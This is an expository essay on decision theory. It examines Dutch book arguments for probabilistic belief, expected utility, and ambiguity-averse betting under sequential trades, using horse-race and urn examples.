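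Sometimes a bettor faces a sure loss even though nothing is wrong with his present odds. The philosopher David Christensen imagines a man who has taken a drug that will convince him, an hour from now, that he can fly. Suppose he would sell a $1 ticket on his flying for a penny now and will buy one for 90 cents in an hour. A bookmaker who makes both trades takes 89 cents from him for certain. The man would be foolish to protect himself by deciding now that he can probably fly. He should instead not bet until the drug wears off.

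### One price for buying and selling

In all these books, the bettor buys and sells at the same price. Gillies explains why with the example of a share dealer. If the dealer knows that a customer wants to sell, he will quote less than he thinks the shares are worth, and if he knows that the customer wants to buy, he will quote more. To get the dealer's honest opinion, the customer must ask for a price without saying which he wants to do. Similarly, a bettor must name his odds before his opponent chooses a side.

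But real dealers quote two prices, as Gillies admits, and a bettor can do the same or refuse to bet. If his buying prices for the three horses add up to no more than $1 and his selling prices to at least $1, no combination of the three tickets guarantees him a loss. He may want a gap because a seller has the use of the money until the race and a buyer does not, or because he distrusts unknown odds on principle.

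Some defenders of the argument therefore imagine a bettor who has to post odds and let an opponent choose the side and the stake. If the opponent wants to win, posting inconsistent odds is imprudent. But even here the best odds to post may not match what it is reasonable to believe. Suppose the bettor has to price a ticket that pays $1 if the millionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. Ten cents is a sensible price for someone who has not looked up the digit. But the digit could not be different, so one side of the bet loses at that price in every possible case. The opponent has to know the digit to choose the right side, so his profit is more like winnings from a fixed race than proof that the bettor was unreasonable.

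### Adding up bets judged one at a time

The bookmaker can sell the original bettor all three tickets only if the bettor prices each one as if he held no others. The roulette player who covers every number prices his bets the same way.

People often have good reason to consider their bets together, because two bets can each be acceptable alone but not as a pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets in the hope of winning enough for a newspaper, but he would not make both and risk having to walk home.

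Ramsey thought that a person with inconsistent odds would choose differently depending on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The philosopher Brad Armendt describes this inconsistency as a divided mind. A Comet ticket and a Dancer ticket together pay the same as a ticket on "Comet or Dancer". A bettor who values the pair at 80 cents and the combined ticket at 70 has therefore put two prices on the same payoff.

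This is a good objection to somebody who would pay 80 cents for the pair. But a bettor who quotes 50 cents for one ticket and 30 for the other would not necessarily pay 80 for both. The argument depends on assuming that he would, and that assumption is most of what is needed to show that his prices should add up.

### Value in proportion to money

Even a perfect maximiser of expected utility might refuse to bet at the prices in these examples. Suppose a woman has $100, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and she gives Comet a probability of 0.5. The most she will pay for a ticket that pays $100 if Comet wins is $43.75. At that price she ends up with either $156.25 or $56.25, whose square roots are 12.5 and 7.5. Their average is 10, the square root of the $100 she has now. By a similar calculation, she will not sell such a ticket for less than $56.25. She therefore satisfies every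 axiom of expected utility theory but will neither buy nor sell at the supposedly fair price of $50.

A bettor who likes risk causes more trouble for the argument. Suppose he also has $100 and gives Comet a probability of 0.5, but his utility is the square of his wealth. Considering each ticket by itself, he would pay up to $63.40 for a $100 ticket on Comet and the same for a $100 ticket on the rest of the field. If he bought both at those prices, he would pay $126.80 for a certain $100.

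He would not do so if he maximised expected utility over his whole position. Once he had bought the first ticket for $63.40, he would pay only $36.60 for the second and break even. Judging whole positions protects him, as it protected the agent with Quiggin's rank-dependent preferences, who does not maximise expected utility. A bookmaker can exploit both of them if they must judge each bet singly, but neither if they may judge whole positions, so the Dutch book does not distinguish those who maximise expected utility from those who do not.

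De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small, since most people then value each extra dollar about as much as the next. Ramsey worried that people would not take very small bets seriously. Gillies thinks an experimenter can find a stake small enough to do the bettor no harm but large enough to make him think.

But even when the stakes are small, a bettor's prices do not always match her beliefs. Suppose Comet's owner will have $400 if Comet wins and $100 otherwise, and her utility is again the square root of her wealth. An extra penny is worth half as much to her if Comet wins as if it loses. Though she thinks Comet has an even chance, she will therefore price a small ticket on Comet at a third of what it pays, and one on the rest of the field at two thirds. These prices differ from her probabilities, but nobody can make a Dutch book against her because the two fractions add up to one.

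Ramsey preferred to measure the stakes in utility, which removes the difficulty about wealth. Gillies thinks it virtually impossible to find a satisfactory measure, and doubts that anyone can compare an hour's swimming with an hour's reading on a single scale. Economists later solved part of the problem by paying bets in chances on a roulette wheel. But a bettor who prices a bet by multiplying its payoff in utility by its probability is already maximising expected utility, so the argument cannot also prove that he should. The forum post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* similarly suggests that no successful Dutch-book defence of probabilistic belief can be separated from decision theory.

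### Letting expected utility set the price

Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that the argument derives the wrong prices from inconsistent beliefs, and Leszek Wroński and Michał Godziszewski repeated the objection in 2017. The argument assumes that a bettor who is 50 per cent confident that Comet will win will pay 50 cents for a Comet ticket, whatever he thinks of the other horses. Hedden holds that the bettor should work out the ticket's expected utility from his beliefs, even if they are inconsistent.

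Suppose the original prices of 50, 40 and 30 cents express the bettor's degrees of belief, and a dollar is always worth the same to him. If he pays x dollars for a Comet ticket, he gains 1 − x if Comet wins, which has a weight of 0.5, and loses x if either of the other horses wins, which has a total weight of 0.7. He breaks even when x is 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 42 cents. The same method gives break-even prices of about 33 cents for Bramble and 25 cents for Dancer. These prices add up to $1, so the bookmaker can no longer profit from selling him all three tickets, although his beliefs are as inconsistent as before.

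Richard Pettigrew replies in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. He suggests that both ways of setting prices might be permissible, in which case inconsistent beliefs would at least permit a sure loss. He also shows that a bettor who follows Hedden's rule can still make a choice that leaves him worse off in every case. In an example that he adapts from Hedden, the bettor is 70 per cent confident in Comet and 80 per cent confident in "Comet or Bramble", but has no confidence at all in Dancer or in "Bramble or Dancer". He has to choose between two options with these payoffs in utility:

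| | Comet wins | Bramble wins | Dancer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Option A is better whichever horse wins, but the bettor chooses Option B. Option A pays the same on Bramble and Dancer, so he groups those horses and values the option at 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. Option B pays the same on Comet and Bramble, so he groups those instead and values the option at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2.

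Pettigrew proves that some pair of options will mislead a bettor in this way unless his beliefs are probabilities, or probabilities scaled down by a common factor. A bettor with scaled-down beliefs might be only 90 per cent confident that some horse will win, and proportionately less confident in each horse. For such cases, Pettigrew considers Dima and Esther, who both have no confidence that it will stay dry. Dima is 1 per cent confident of rain and Esther is 99 per cent confident. Under Hedden's rule, both should pay £99 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. Pettigrew thinks Dima is surely allowed to refuse, so in cases like hers the price should match her confidence in rain. By the same reasoning, the bettor who is only 90 per cent confident that some horse will win should sell for £90 a ticket that is certain to pay £100.

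This reply effectively defends consistent beliefs, but the bettor in the horse-race example could avoid the mistake without changing his beliefs about the individual horses. He makes it because he groups the horses differently for each option. If he always weighed Comet, Bramble and Dancer separately, he would use the same weights for both options and choose A, much as the squaring agent could escape by keeping to one division of the wheel. Pettigrew also assumes that the bettor maximises expected utility, so his reply cannot be used to show that the bettor should.

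### Inconsistency without a loss

Some philosophers now treat the Dutch book as a sign that the bettor's beliefs are inconsistent, without claiming that he will lose anything. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, compares somebody who believes a claim more strongly than "this claim or another" with somebody who accepts the claim but rejects "this claim or another". He argues that a person's beliefs justify regarding certain odds as fair, whether or not the person ever bets. On his view, inconsistent beliefs justify regarding every bet in some set as fair, even though the bets cannot all be fair because together they are certain to lose.

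Patrick Maher criticised several such arguments in 1997, saying that they tend to rest on assumptions their opponents deny. He also argued that Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who had made a similar case, could not explain what a fair bet is without referring to preference and utility. The old difficulty about adding up bets applies here too, since a person can think that each of three tickets has a fair price and deny that the three together do.

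Christensen later restricted the argument to people who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He concluded that if inconsistent beliefs are defective in these people, they are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defect may lie in combining those beliefs with those preferences, so the same beliefs might be harmless in someone with different preferences. But it accepts that, given substantial assumptions about how people choose, the laws of probability may be something like consistency rules for beliefs that guide action.

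Even if Christensen is right, his argument does little to support Omohundro's claim that the agent would waste resources, because the agent loses nothing from an inconsistency that nobody bets on.

### From betting prices to expected utility

Somebody who must buy or sell small tickets, one at a time, with an opponent who wants his money should set prices that obey the rules of probability. But he could quote 50, 30 and 20 cents for $1 tickets on the three horses and still choose the sure million and the 10% ticket in Allais's two roulette-wheel choices, because his small bets do not commit him to any particular way of ranking gambles for millions.

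We could fill this gap by requiring him to price tickets in proportion to the stake, however large, but then he would have to value a $1 million ticket on Comet at exactly $500,000. Expected utility theory allows people to be more cautious than that about large sums, so an argument meant to support the theory would count many people who follow it as irrational.

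## A bettor who avoids unknown odds

The bettors so far had a probability for every horse, even when their probabilities were inconsistent. A bettor who knows nothing about a horse may have no probability for it, and may prefer to bet on a horse whose chances she knows. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. The standard examples come from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961).

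One of his examples uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. We can turn the urn into a race between three horses called Red, Black and Yellow. Everybody agrees that Red has a one in three chance of winning. Black and Yellow share the other two thirds, but nobody knows how. A bettor makes two choices between tickets that pay $100:

- a ticket on Red, or a ticket on Black
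- a ticket on "Red or Yellow", or a ticket on "Black or Yellow"

Many people choose Red over Black and then "Black or Yellow" over "Red or Yellow". Red has a known chance of one in three, while Black's chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. "Black or Yellow" has a known chance of two in three, while "Red or Yellow" could have as little as one in three.

No probabilities fit both choices. Someone who prefers the Red ticket because it is more likely to pay must think Red more likely to win than Black. But both tickets in the second choice pay if Yellow wins, so someone who prefers "Black or Yellow" must think Black more likely to win than Red. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, the horse-race counterpart of independence. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount when some event occurs, that amount should not affect the choice between them. In their survey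 of the subject, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) consider ambiguity ubiquitous in the real world.

### Rating a bet by its lowest expected utility

Ellsberg thought that these choices were deliberate and followed a simple rule. People do not expect the worst, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward a precise rule in this spirit. Their agent has a set of probabilities, C, where an expected utility maximiser has only one. It works out a bet's expected utility under every member of C and rates the bet by the lowest result. For a bet f on the three horses:

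V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of p(Red)u(f(Red)) + p(Black)u(f(Black)) + p(Yellow)u(f(Yellow))

Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part II* describes the rule as a hybrid of expected utility and maximin, a more pessimistic rule that ranks acts only by their worst outcomes. If C has a single member, the agent maximises expected utility.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a set of probabilities that suits the race. Red's probability is exactly 1/3, Black's is anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12, and Yellow has the rest. If the bettor values every dollar equally, each ticket's expected payoff changes linearly with Black's probability, so its lowest value is at one end of the range.

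| $100 ticket | If Black's chance is 1/4 | If Black's chance is 5/12 | Her valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $25.00 | $41.67 | $25.00 |
| Red or Yellow | $75.00 | $58.33 | $58.33 |
| Black or Yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

She chooses Red and "Black or Yellow", as Ellsberg predicted. She judges a ticket on Black using Black's lowest chance of winning, and a ticket on "Red or Yellow" using Black's highest.

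### When the unknown odds cost her nothing

A bookmaker can easily make this bettor lose money if she judges each ticket alone. Suppose that only two horses run, that she gives each a chance of between 40 and 60 per cent, and that she holds a ticket on each that pays $100 if the horse wins. She values each ticket at $40, so she sells each for $41 and gives up a certain $100 for $82.

She avoids this by judging her whole position. Her two tickets together guarantee $100. If she sells the first for x dollars, she is left with x dollars and a ticket worth $40 to her, so she will not sell it for less than $60. She will then sell the second for $40 or more, so she gets at least $100 for the pair.

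She also cannot reach a sure loss through any series of trades that ends before the race. If one position pays more than another whichever horse wins, its expected utility is higher under every probability in her set, and its lowest expected utility is therefore higher too. The same reasoning protects the agent with Quiggin's rank-dependent preferences.

She can still miss a sure gain if she does not look ahead. Suppose she starts with no tickets, and somebody offers her a ticket on one horse and then a ticket on the other, at $45 each. She would pay at most $40 for the first, so she refuses it, and then refuses the second for the same reason. Buying both would have earned her $10. If she knows the second offer is coming, she can see the pair is worth $100 and buy both.

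Her rule also explains why a bettor might quote different prices for buying and selling. When she holds no tickets, she will pay at most $40 for a ticket on either horse and ask at least $60 to sell one whose payout she must cover. As before, this gap protects her from a Dutch book.

### Two swaps and an announcement

A trader can exploit a bettor who judges whole positions only if some news arrives between the trader's offers. Suppose the three-horse race has a close finish. A steward will first announce whether Yellow won and, if it lost, will name the winner later.

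The bettor holds a ticket on "Red or Yellow", which she values at $58.33. Before the announcement, a trader offers to swap it for a ticket on "Black or Yellow" if she pays $1. She values the new ticket at $66.67, so she accepts.

If Yellow has won, she collects $100, as she would have with her old ticket, but she has lost $1. If Yellow has lost, she has to revise her probabilities. The most obvious method is to conditionalise each probability in her set. The table shows the results for the ends and the middle of the range.

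| Black's chance before the news | Yellow's chance before the news | Red's chance once Yellow has lost | Black's chance once Yellow has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5/12 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5/12 | 1/4 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

Her ticket now pays only if Black has won. The lowest chance of that is 3/7, so she values the ticket at $42.86. Red's lowest chance is 4/9, so she would value a ticket on Red at $44.44. The trader offers to exchange her ticket for one on Red if she pays another $1, and she accepts. Her new ticket pays exactly what her original ticket would have paid, but she is $2 poorer.

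| | Yellow wins | Red wins | Black wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| After the trades | $99 | $98 | −$2 |

Her preference reverses because the announcement removes a hedge. While Yellow can still win, any reduction in Black's chance is matched by an increase in Yellow's, so a ticket on both horses has known odds. Once Yellow has lost, the ticket pays only if Black wins, and the odds of that are unknown.

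A different way of updating might not help her. Gilboa and Schmeidler later studied a rule that keeps only the probabilities under which the news was most likely. Yellow was most likely to lose if Black's chance was 5/12, so under this rule she gives Red a chance of 4/9 and Black a chance of 5/9. She then prefers Black and refuses the second swap. But the trader can still take money from her if she starts with a ticket on Black alone. She pays $1 to swap it for Red before the announcement, because she values Red at $33.33 and Black at $25. If Yellow loses, she pays another $1 to swap back.

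As Hanany and Klibanoff explain, once Yellow has lost, the choice between Red and Black looks the same whether or not her ticket would have paid on Yellow. A bettor who considers only what can still happen must therefore make the same choice in both cases, but Ellsberg's pattern requires different choices. The croupier's announcement created the same conflict for agents with Allais's preferences. A theory that allows Ellsberg's pattern in this race has to relax either dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to go on preferring the plan that it judged best at the start, or consequentialism, which here means ignoring whatever can no longer happen. The experiment in *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021) tested which of the two people violate.

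### Planning around the reversal

A sophisticated bettor gives up the first axiom but predicts her own later choices. In the trader's sequence, she foresees that she would swap Black for Red if Yellow lost, so she refuses to pay for "Black or Yellow" and keeps her original ticket and her money.

Siniscalchi (2011) analyses this kind of planning in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*. In a close variant of his example, the bettor chooses between two tickets that each pay $100 if Yellow wins. If Yellow loses, the safe ticket pays $50, while the flexible ticket lets her choose between a $100 ticket on Red and a $100 ticket on Black. The safe ticket is worth at least 0.25 × $100 + 0.75 × $50 = $62.50 to her. The flexible ticket would be worth $66.67 if she could commit to Black, but she knows she would choose Red, which makes it worth only $58.33, so she takes the safe ticket.

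Nobody can directly observe what such a planner expects to do later, so economists have often described the planner as several selves, one for each point in time, playing a game against each other. Siniscalchi objects that this departs from economists' usual view of a person as a single agent. He works instead from how the agent ranks whole decision problems at the start. If the bettor would pay extra for a flexible ticket that removed the option of Red, but nothing to keep the option of Black open alongside Red, we can infer that she expects to choose Red and would rather not. Siniscalchi proves that, under suitable assumptions, such rankings are enough to determine everything a sophisticated planner will do.

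But this bettor will also pay to avoid free information. Suppose she can choose between "Red or Yellow" and "Black or Yellow" either before or after the steward's announcement. If she chooses before, she takes "Black or Yellow", worth $66.67. If she waits, she will pick Red if Yellow loses, so waiting is worth $58.33. She would therefore pay up to $8.33 to choose before the announcement. An expected utility maximiser would never do so, because she could always ignore what she heard.

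Siniscalchi thinks the bettor turns down the information simply because she wants to limit what she can do later. If she could hear the announcement after making a final choice, she would have no reason to avoid it. This is a good answer to the charge that she fears knowledge, but a trader can still profit from her. Suppose she owns "Black or Yellow", and the trader tells her that if Yellow loses, he will offer to swap Black for Red for $1. She knows she would accept, which lowers the value of her ticket to about $57.58. She would pay him up to about $9 not to make the offer, although she could keep her ticket for nothing by refusing it.

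### Restricting the set of probabilities

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both axioms by limiting which sets of probabilities an agent may use. They require the set to be "rectangular", which means that combining one member's probabilities for the first piece of news with the probabilities that other members give after that news always produces another member of the set. They prove that agents who use the lowest-expected-utility rule and ignore whatever can no longer happen are dynamically consistent exactly when their sets are rectangular and they update each member by conditionalisation.

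The bettor's set is not rectangular. Yellow's chance of losing is at most 3/4, and Red's chance once Yellow has lost is at most 4/7, but these figures come from different members of the set. To combine them, she would have to add a member in which Red's chance is 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Combining the lowest figures, 7/12 and 4/9, gives Red a chance of 7/27, or about 26 per cent.

With the enlarged set, she still values "Red or Yellow" at $58.33, but "Black or Yellow" is worth only (1 − 3/7) of $100, or $57.14. She no longer wants the trader's first swap, so she loses nothing, but she also no longer makes the second of Ellsberg's two choices. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback in an example of their own, and conclude that dynamic consistency may be problematic in such settings.

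The enlarged set also seems odd because it lets Red's chance vary between 26 and 43 per cent, although everybody agrees that it is one in three. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probabilities an agent considers possible from the set it uses to rank its options. The second set includes the effect of reasoning backwards from later choices. On this view, the bettor can still believe that Red's chance is one in three while ranking her tickets as though it were uncertain.

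Rectangular sets are more natural where uncertainty unfolds in steps. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a quantity goes up or down by one unit each period. The agent thinks the chance of a rise lies in some range around a half and that past movements do not affect it. This description already specifies what the agent expects at each step, so building a rectangular set from it discards nothing the agent knew. Epstein and Schneider believe many problems in finance and macroeconomics are like this.

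The bettor must also know what kind of announcement to expect. If the steward first announced whether Red had won, her original set would already be rectangular, but the enlarged set would not be. So a set that protects her against one announcement may leave her exposed to another, which matters if the trader can decide what to reveal.

### Updating in line with the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff instead give up consequentialism, so that the bettor can keep both of Ellsberg's choices and carry out her plan. After the news, she updates only some of the probabilities in her set. Which ones she updates depends on what she chose before and what else she could have chosen.

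If she holds a ticket on "Black or Yellow" and Yellow loses, she can keep only the probabilities that now give Red a chance of between 4/9 and 1/2. Black's lowest chance is then 1/2 and Red's is 4/9, so she values Black at $50 and Red at $44.44 and refuses the trader's second swap. If she holds a ticket on Red alone when Yellow loses, she can keep only the probabilities that give Red a chance of between 1/2 and 4/7. She then values Red at $50 and Black at $42.86, so she holds on to her ticket. The trader can no longer sell her a ticket and later charge her to reverse the trade.

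In these two cases, she could use a single updated probability of 1/2 for each horse, which would make her indifferent between Red and Black whatever she held. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this does not always work by adding a third option. Suppose she could also choose to receive $52 for certain if Yellow loses. This does not change her choices at the start. With nothing on Yellow, the new option is worth at least $30.33, against $33.33 for Red. With $100 on Yellow, it is worth at least $64, against $66.67 for Black.

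Once Yellow has lost, however, a bettor who planned to keep Red must prefer it to a certain $52, so every probability she uses must give Red a chance of at least 52 per cent. The same holds for Black if she planned to keep Black. No probability can give both colours a chance of at least 52 per cent, so her updated set of probabilities has to depend on which plan she made.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom's *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011) later gave algorithms for the updates. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the method to other models of ambiguity aversion, including some based on regret.

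This bettor resembles a resolute agent, but a resolute agent may have to act against its current preference to follow its plan, whereas her preference has changed to agree with the plan. She loses nothing to the trader and keeps the preferences that made her a target.

### Whether the cure is worse than the disease

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think that all these remedies make matters worse. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an early version of the article published as *The ambiguity aversion literature*, they adopt Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality. A choice is rational if the person who made it would not regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision that adds no new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable when people make them once, but fail this test when people see what they imply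 over time.

Their main example against bettors who keep to a plan concerns sunk costs. Before the race, the bettor can pay $3 to receive $10 instead of nothing if Yellow wins. She then hears whether Yellow won. If it did not, she chooses between a ticket that pays $10 if Red wins and one that pays $10 if Black wins. Keeping to her best plan means choosing Black if she paid the $3 and Red if she did not. But she cannot recover the $3, and paying it changes neither the news nor the tickets she can now choose. Economics teachers try to persuade students to ignore such costs.

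The bettor's choice depends on whether she would have won money had Yellow won, not on whether she spent the $3. She would still choose Black if somebody had given her the $10 on Yellow as a present, and she would choose Red if she had spent the $3 on a sandwich. Machina's defence of counting risks already borne also applies here, and it is equally strong in this case and the roulette case.

Another of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections is harder to answer. They hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, when Yellow loses, a bettor who holds "Black or Yellow" drops every probability that makes Black less likely than Red, while a bettor with the same evidence who holds Red drops every probability that makes Black more likely than Red. Each seems to have adjusted her beliefs to favour the horse she holds. Machina's agent did not have this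 problem at the roulette wheel, because everybody agreed on the probabilities and only the agent's preferences depended on the past.

A defender could use Epstein and Schneider's distinction to say that the bettor has changed only the set she uses to rank her tickets, not her opinion of the horses. She would then not be guilty of wishful thinking, but we could no longer infer her beliefs from her bets, which was the purpose of Ramsey's and de Finetti's method.

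None of this shows that a bettor who keeps to her plan loses money. After Yellow loses, she still has the ticket she wanted, and she hasn't paid anyone to put her back where she started. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask whether she is rational, and someone could agree with them that she is irrational without finding that she has wasted any resources. Omohundro's argument applies only to the bettor who swaps back and the one who pays to stop the trader from making his offer.

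Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why people make Ellsberg's choices. Outside the laboratory, somebody else can often influence unknown odds. A stranger who offers a ticket on Black may know that Black is lame, and a person who fills an urn may leave out the colour that others want to bet on. Being wary of such bets is sensible, and an expected utility maximiser would be wary too. On this account, people mistakenly carry this good habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds.

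Even so, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing real weaknesses in the standard theory, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one. The bettor who knows nothing about Black and Yellow can protect herself from every trader in this race by giving each horse a probability of one third and maximising expected utility. She would be equally safe if she gave Black a probability of one half and Yellow one sixth, so the threat of losing money gives her no reason to prefer either set of probabilities.

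## Bets that combine a horse race with a roulette wheel

Ramsey and de Finetti tried to infer a bettor's beliefs from her prices, but a price in dollars also depends on how much she wants the dollars. Anscombe and Aumann avoided this difficulty by comparing a bet on a horse with a spin of a roulette wheel for the same prize.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, explain that Anscombe and Aumann began with two senses of "probability". One is how plausible something is, and the other is how often it happens in repeated trials. The outcomes of a roulette wheel have probabilities in the second sense, but the outcomes of a single horse race have them only in the first. Anscombe and Aumann planned to define the first kind of probability using the second.

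### Measuring belief with a wheel

Suppose Comet, Bramble and Dancer are running again, and the winner determines which wheel the bettor spins. Her chance of winning $100 is 30 per cent on Comet's wheel, 50 per cent on Bramble's and 10 per cent on Dancer's.

As before, her probability for each horse is its matching chance, the known chance of winning $100 that she likes exactly as much as a ticket paying $100 if that horse wins. Suppose the matching chances are 50 per cent for Comet, 30 per cent for Bramble and 20 per cent for Dancer. Her attitude to financial risk does not affect these chances, because she is comparing two ways of getting the same prize.

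Now imagine a single wheel that she spins before the race. It gives her a Comet ticket with probability 0.3, a Bramble ticket with probability 0.5, a Dancer ticket with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If Comet wins, she gets $100 only if the wheel gave her the Comet ticket, so her chance is 30 per cent. It is 50 per cent if Bramble wins and 10 per cent if Dancer wins, as in the original gamble. Only the order has changed, and Anscombe and Aumann assume that she does not care about the order. She can therefore value the original gamble by replacing each ticket on the single wheel with its matching chance:

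0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32

The gamble is worth as much to her as a 32 per cent chance of $100, so its expected utility is 0.32 if winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. If the chances on the three wheels had added up to more than one, they would not have fitted on a single wheel, but she could have scaled them all down, found the value and scaled it back up.

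The same method explains, without a bookmaker or a loss, why her probabilities add up to one. A wheel that gives her one of the three tickets, each with probability one third, gives her a one in three chance of $100 whichever horse wins. Her three matching chances must therefore average one third, so they add up to one.

### Paying bets in chances of a prize

In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith suggested using chances of a prize as the stakes in bets. Suppose the prize is $100 and the wheel has 100 pockets. The bettor owns some pockets and wins the prize if the ball lands in one of them. If she thinks Comet has an even chance of winning, an offer of 20 extra pockets if Comet wins raises her chance of the prize by 10 percentage points. She should value that offer exactly as much as 10 extra pockets for certain.

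Her attitude to money makes no difference. If she already has $100 and her utility is the square root of her wealth, winning the prize raises her utility from 10 to about 14.14. Each pocket therefore adds about 0.0414 to her expected utility, however many she already owns. If her utility were the square of her wealth, each pocket would add 300. In both cases, 20 pockets on Comet are worth the same to her as 10 pockets for certain. For anybody who maximises expected utility, the value of one ticket no longer depends on which others she holds, so this also resolves the worry about adding up bets.

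A bookmaker can still exploit inconsistent odds. Suppose a bettor owns 12 pockets and will trade 5 of them for a ticket that returns 10 pockets if Comet wins, 4 for the same ticket on Bramble and 3 for the same ticket on Dancer. He trades all 12 pockets for the three tickets and gets 10 back, so he is two pockets down whichever horse wins. But he is worse off only if the ball lands in one of the two pockets he lost. The bets are certain to lower his chance of the prize by two percentage points, but they are not certain to lose him any money.

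The method also works for many agents who do not maximise expected utility. When there is only one prize, Quiggin's rank-dependent agent prefers a higher chance of it to a lower one. If this agent thinks Comet has an even chance of winning and judges gambles by their overall chance of yielding the prize, it too will exchange 20 pockets on Comet for 10 pockets that count whichever horse wins.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos build on this idea by deriving probabilities from bets on a single prize, without a utility function. They use two main axioms. The first is that if two bets are equally good whichever horse wins, they are equally good before the race. The second applies when a bettor likes a bet on Comet as much as a bet on red. If the same further condition is added to both bets, such as a second wheel landing on red, she must still like them equally. She must also like them equally if both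 bets gain the same extra ways to win when the second wheel lands on black.

These axioms do not constrain choices between prizes of different sizes, so a bettor can satisfy both of them and still choose Allais's sure million and 10% ticket. Paying bets in chances therefore strengthens the argument that beliefs should be probabilities, but not the argument that the agent should maximise expected utility.

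### Judging a gamble by its overall chances

Smith's method no longer assumes that the bettor values money in proportion to its amount, but it does assume that she judges a multi-stage gamble by the overall chance of each prize. To exchange 20 pockets on Comet for 10 whichever horse wins, she has to multiply her probability for Comet by the chance on the wheel. An agent that values gambles stage by stage, like the one that would pay the croupier to announce the full result at once, may not do this.

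People often fail to multiply chances in this way, even when they know every chance involved. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, the economist Yoram Halevy compared people's valuations of bets on four urns. The people who were not averse to unknown odds were almost exactly those who combined known chances correctly. Later experimenters found a much weaker link. If Halevy's result is right, the wheel is least reliable for measuring the beliefs of people who avoid unknown odds.

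The assumption is hard to test without relying on something like it. Experimenters often ask subjects to make many choices and then pay them for one picked at random, which turns the whole experiment into a gamble with several stages. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) designed the experiment in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* to take account of this possible effect.

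### Raiffa's coin

Anscombe and Aumann's other assumption is that the order of the race and the spin does not matter. This is a problem for the bettor who avoids unknown odds. Suppose again that only two horses run, and that she judges each bet by its lowest expected utility and rates a $100 ticket on either horse at $40.

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested that someone like her should toss a fair coin to choose her ticket, taking the one on horse 1 if it lands heads and the one on horse 2 if it lands tails. Whichever horse wins, she has an even chance of holding the winning ticket and collecting $100. The unknown odds no longer matter, so the arrangement should be worth $50 to her.

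The calculation is convincing if the coin toss comes after the race. But if the toss comes first, heads leaves her with a ticket on horse 1 and tails with a ticket on horse 2, and she values each ticket at $40. If she values the arrangement by what she will hold after the toss, it is worth only $40 to her. Anscombe and Aumann's assumptions require the arrangement to have the same value in either order, so her preferences must violate at least one of those assumptions.

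Economists have since used this difference to define ambiguity aversion. The two tickets hedge each other, because each pays when the other does not. According to Bastianello and Vergopoulos, the economist David Schmeidler characterised ambiguity aversion as a preference for mixing such bets over holding either one. In the usual version of Anscombe and Aumann's framework, the race comes before the spin. According to *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* (2024), this order makes no difference under expected utility but rules out plausible choices by people who are averse to ambiguity. For example, the framework cannot describe somebody who values a ticket chosen by coin toss at $40.

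### What the order can cost

Whether the bettor loses money depends on how she treats the toss. Suppose she has $49 and values the arrangement at $50 even though the toss comes first, because she considers every combination of horse and coin together. She pays $49 for it. After the toss, she considers only the ticket in her hand, which she values at $40, and a trader offers her $41 for it. She accepts whether the coin landed heads or tails, so she has $41 instead of $49 before the race starts, a sure loss of $8. Green found the same kind of loss for agents that prefer a mixture of two lotteries to each of them.

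A more cautious bettor foresees that the ticket will be worth only $40 to her after the toss. She refuses to pay even $45 for it, though she would have paid that if the toss had come after the race. By refusing, she neither takes a sure loss nor gives up a sure gain, since the ticket might have paid nothing.

But a trader can charge this bettor for changing the order. Suppose she owns the arrangement with the toss first, and he offers to keep the coin covered until the race is over if she pays him $9. She accepts, because covering the coin raises the arrangement's value to her from $40 to $50. But covering it doesn't change what the arrangement pays in any of the four combinations of horse and coin, so she is $9 worse off in every one. The trader can do this only once, because she will not pay to have the coin uncovered again.

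A resolute bettor values the arrangement at $50 in either order and keeps her ticket after the toss, so she will neither pay to change the order nor sell the ticket for $41.

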